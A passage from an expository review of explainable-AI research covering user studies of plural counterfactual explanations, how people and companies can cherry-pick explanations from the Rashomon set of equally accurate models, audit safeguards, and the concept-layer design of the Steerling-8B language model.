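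They also doubt that the network could rely on some of these concepts. The median detection score, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but "shower", one of the concepts used to explain it, scored 18.8%. A network that finds bathrooms more easily than showers is unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by their showers. The comparison favours the classes, though, because a whole network learned to recognise them, while only a linear classifier learned the concepts.

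### One counterfactual or several?

*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of offering people several explanations. In this laboratory study, 112 people without specialist knowledge looked at an automated decision on a loan application. Those who saw several counterfactuals scored higher on a test of understanding and on satisfaction than those who saw one. The researchers also tried tools for comparing the counterfactuals, but the evidence for these tools comes mainly from participants' written comments.

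This is the main experiment that Laugel and colleagues cite in favour of several explanations, and the two papers share two authors, so other researchers need to repeat it. The understanding test may also have favoured the group given several examples, because one part of it was about plurality itself, according to the thesis that contains the study, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023).

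A later study, *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), measured what people do with an explanation. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. They chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, and had to get the student accepted as soon as possible. The algorithm had no data on when the courses ran.

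Participants saw either two counterfactuals, each describing an application that would have succeeded, or a list of skills ranked by importance. The ranked list resembles a concept-based explanation without its numbers. The new applications succeeded 88.1% of the time with two counterfactuals and 72.3% of the time with the list. The time to acceptance depended on the schedule.

| Course schedule | Two counterfactuals | Ranked list |
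|---|---|---|
| Both suggested plans take two semesters | 2.00 semesters | 2.01 semesters |
| One takes two semesters, the other three | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Both take three semesters | 2.95 | 2.36 |

Having a choice helped when at least one option suited the student. When neither did, most participants seem to have followed one of them, although the ranked-list results show that faster plans existed. Some wrote that they had no alternative, so people may treat the options they see as the only ones. The experiment didn't include a group with a single counterfactual, so it can't show how much the second one added.

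### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Three quarters of the participants in that experiment preferred the two counterfactuals to the ranked list. The ranked list was less popular in all three of Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments, although it led to the fastest acceptance when the schedule conflicted with the algorithm's suggestions.

Other studies have found similar gaps. In an experiment described in *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who saw contrasting rules as explanations believed they understood a system better, but they predicted its behaviour no better than people without explanations and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. By contrast, a study by Wang and Yin, described in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), found that counterfactuals improved people's predictions of an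 AI system but did not reliably make them more confident. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) calls the results of user tests mixed and notes that familiarity with the subject may matter more than the explanation.

None of these experiments asked experts to choose between complete concept-based models. The clinicians who rated BC-LLM's concepts judged them one at a time, and the participants who edited a Proto-RSet network already knew which error to look for.

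### Choosing the answer one wants

Offering several explanations also lets people pick the one that confirms what they already believe. Suppose a doctor expects smoking to drive hospital readmissions, and smoking has a large weight in 20% of the equally accurate models. A single model drawn at random has a 20% chance of matching the doctor's expectation. With ten independent draws, the chance that at least one matches is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The doctor may take that model as confirmation, although most of the equally accurate models don't give smoking a large weight. Bove lists biased reasoning among the mistakes users make even when explanations are consistent.

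Someone with an interest in the outcome can exploit the same freedom. A company could search the Rashomon set for a model whose explanation looks harmless, or keep its model and show only some of the true explanations. In the bail example from the DiCE study, showing only the counterfactual with the lesser offence would be accurate but would conceal evidence of racial bias.

Companies also have a plausible excuse for showing very few explanations. Upadhyay and colleagues limited participants to two counterfactuals partly because a large set would let applicants reconstruct the decision rule, which institutions want to keep secret.

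### Safeguards

One safeguard is to fix the selection rule before anyone sees the explanations. The developer writes down the accuracy tolerance, the number of models to train and the criterion for choosing among them, so that an auditor can later check that the developer followed the rule. This prevents the developer from picking a favourite explanation afterwards, but someone could still design the rule to favour one, for instance by leaving "jungle" off the list of concepts.

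Another is to report the whole range of explanations. For the 100 photographs, the range for the jungle would run from 0 to just under 0.5. A developer who preferred the model that ignores the jungle could still use it, but couldn't present it as the only reading of the data.

For Proto-RSet's ellipsoid, a standard formula gives the range of each prototype's weight:

$$w_i^* \pm \sqrt{2\bigl(\theta - \ell(w^*)\bigr)\,(H^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

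In the earlier example with two similar prototypes, each weight can lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 4.3. The range includes zero, so a good model can omit either prototype. If the prototypes had less in common, so that the Hessian contained 0.05 instead of 0.09, the range would be about 0.8 to 3.2, and every good model would use both. Nobody can calculate such a range for all the weights of a deep network. The range across ten trained networks is only a minimum, because an eleventh might fall outside it.

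The chosen model and the rejected ones should also be tested on data that was not used to make the choice. Photographs of half-hidden tigers, for example, could distinguish a model that relies on stripes alone from one that gives the jungle almost equal weight. If the chosen model is no more accurate than the average rejected model, the expert's judgement has not improved accuracy, although the chosen model may still be easier to check.

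### Fixing the concepts before training

Madsen and colleagues, of the AI company Guide Labs, propose settling the list of concepts first and requiring every run to be explained in those terms, rather than offering people a choice of explanations. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

To build the list, they had a language model tag 44 million passages of text. They sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,700 concepts, which a second model used to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

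The researchers then checked whether the concepts made sense to people. Nine people saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to name it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In a second test, eight people rated how well several names fit each of 34 concepts. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and at most 2.72 for the names of related but different concepts. This result is encouraging, but the test covered about 0.1% of the library.

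Their model, Steerling-8B, passes every prediction through a concept layer just before the output. The layer splits the activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each named concept $i$ has a direction $K_i$ and an amount $k_i$. The second sum does the same for a much larger number of unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Since the final step is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. One loss term trains the named concepts to match their labels, and others train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss without duplicating them.

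The design also fixes the reference value for input words, so an absent word is always represented by a masked token. The model learned to handle masked tokens because its main training task was to fill them in. This avoids the unrealistic inputs that make many deletion tests unreliable.

The loss in accuracy seems moderate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3% after using 2 to 16 times as much computation.

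### What a fixed list leaves open

A shared list of concepts makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but it doesn't determine how much weight each concept gets. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that different runs still produce different parameters. If the list contains both "stripes" and "jungle", one run may rely on "stripes" and another on "jungle".

Earlier results suggest that the training procedure determines how similar the runs are. Rashomon CBMs, whose training rewarded variety, relied on very different concepts from the same list, while ordinary CBMs retrained with new seeds mostly relied on the same concepts. Training Steerling-8B several times and comparing the weights would show which group its runs resemble.

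The unnamed concepts can vary more, because nothing fixes their meaning from one run to the next. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 89% of the final model's output, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 2.0 to a score, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the concept layer's share is $3.5/4$, or 88%. The share would be the same if the named concepts contributed only 0.5 and the unnamed ones 3.0, but a reader would understand far less of the prediction.

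Each explanation can also be long, because the model uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. People in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study missed many concepts on a list of just 32.

A different number of clusters or a different language model would have produced a different list of concepts, and Madsen and colleagues expect future lists to be adaptable. An expert who finds that a concept is missing can't add it just by choosing another run.

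An expert who objects to a listed concept can suppress it without switching models. The program pushes the activations away from the concept's direction and lowers the scores of the words associated with it. The model may still rely partly on the concept, because the unnamed concepts can contain some of the same information. A measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training, so this risk is greater in the version that answers users' questions.
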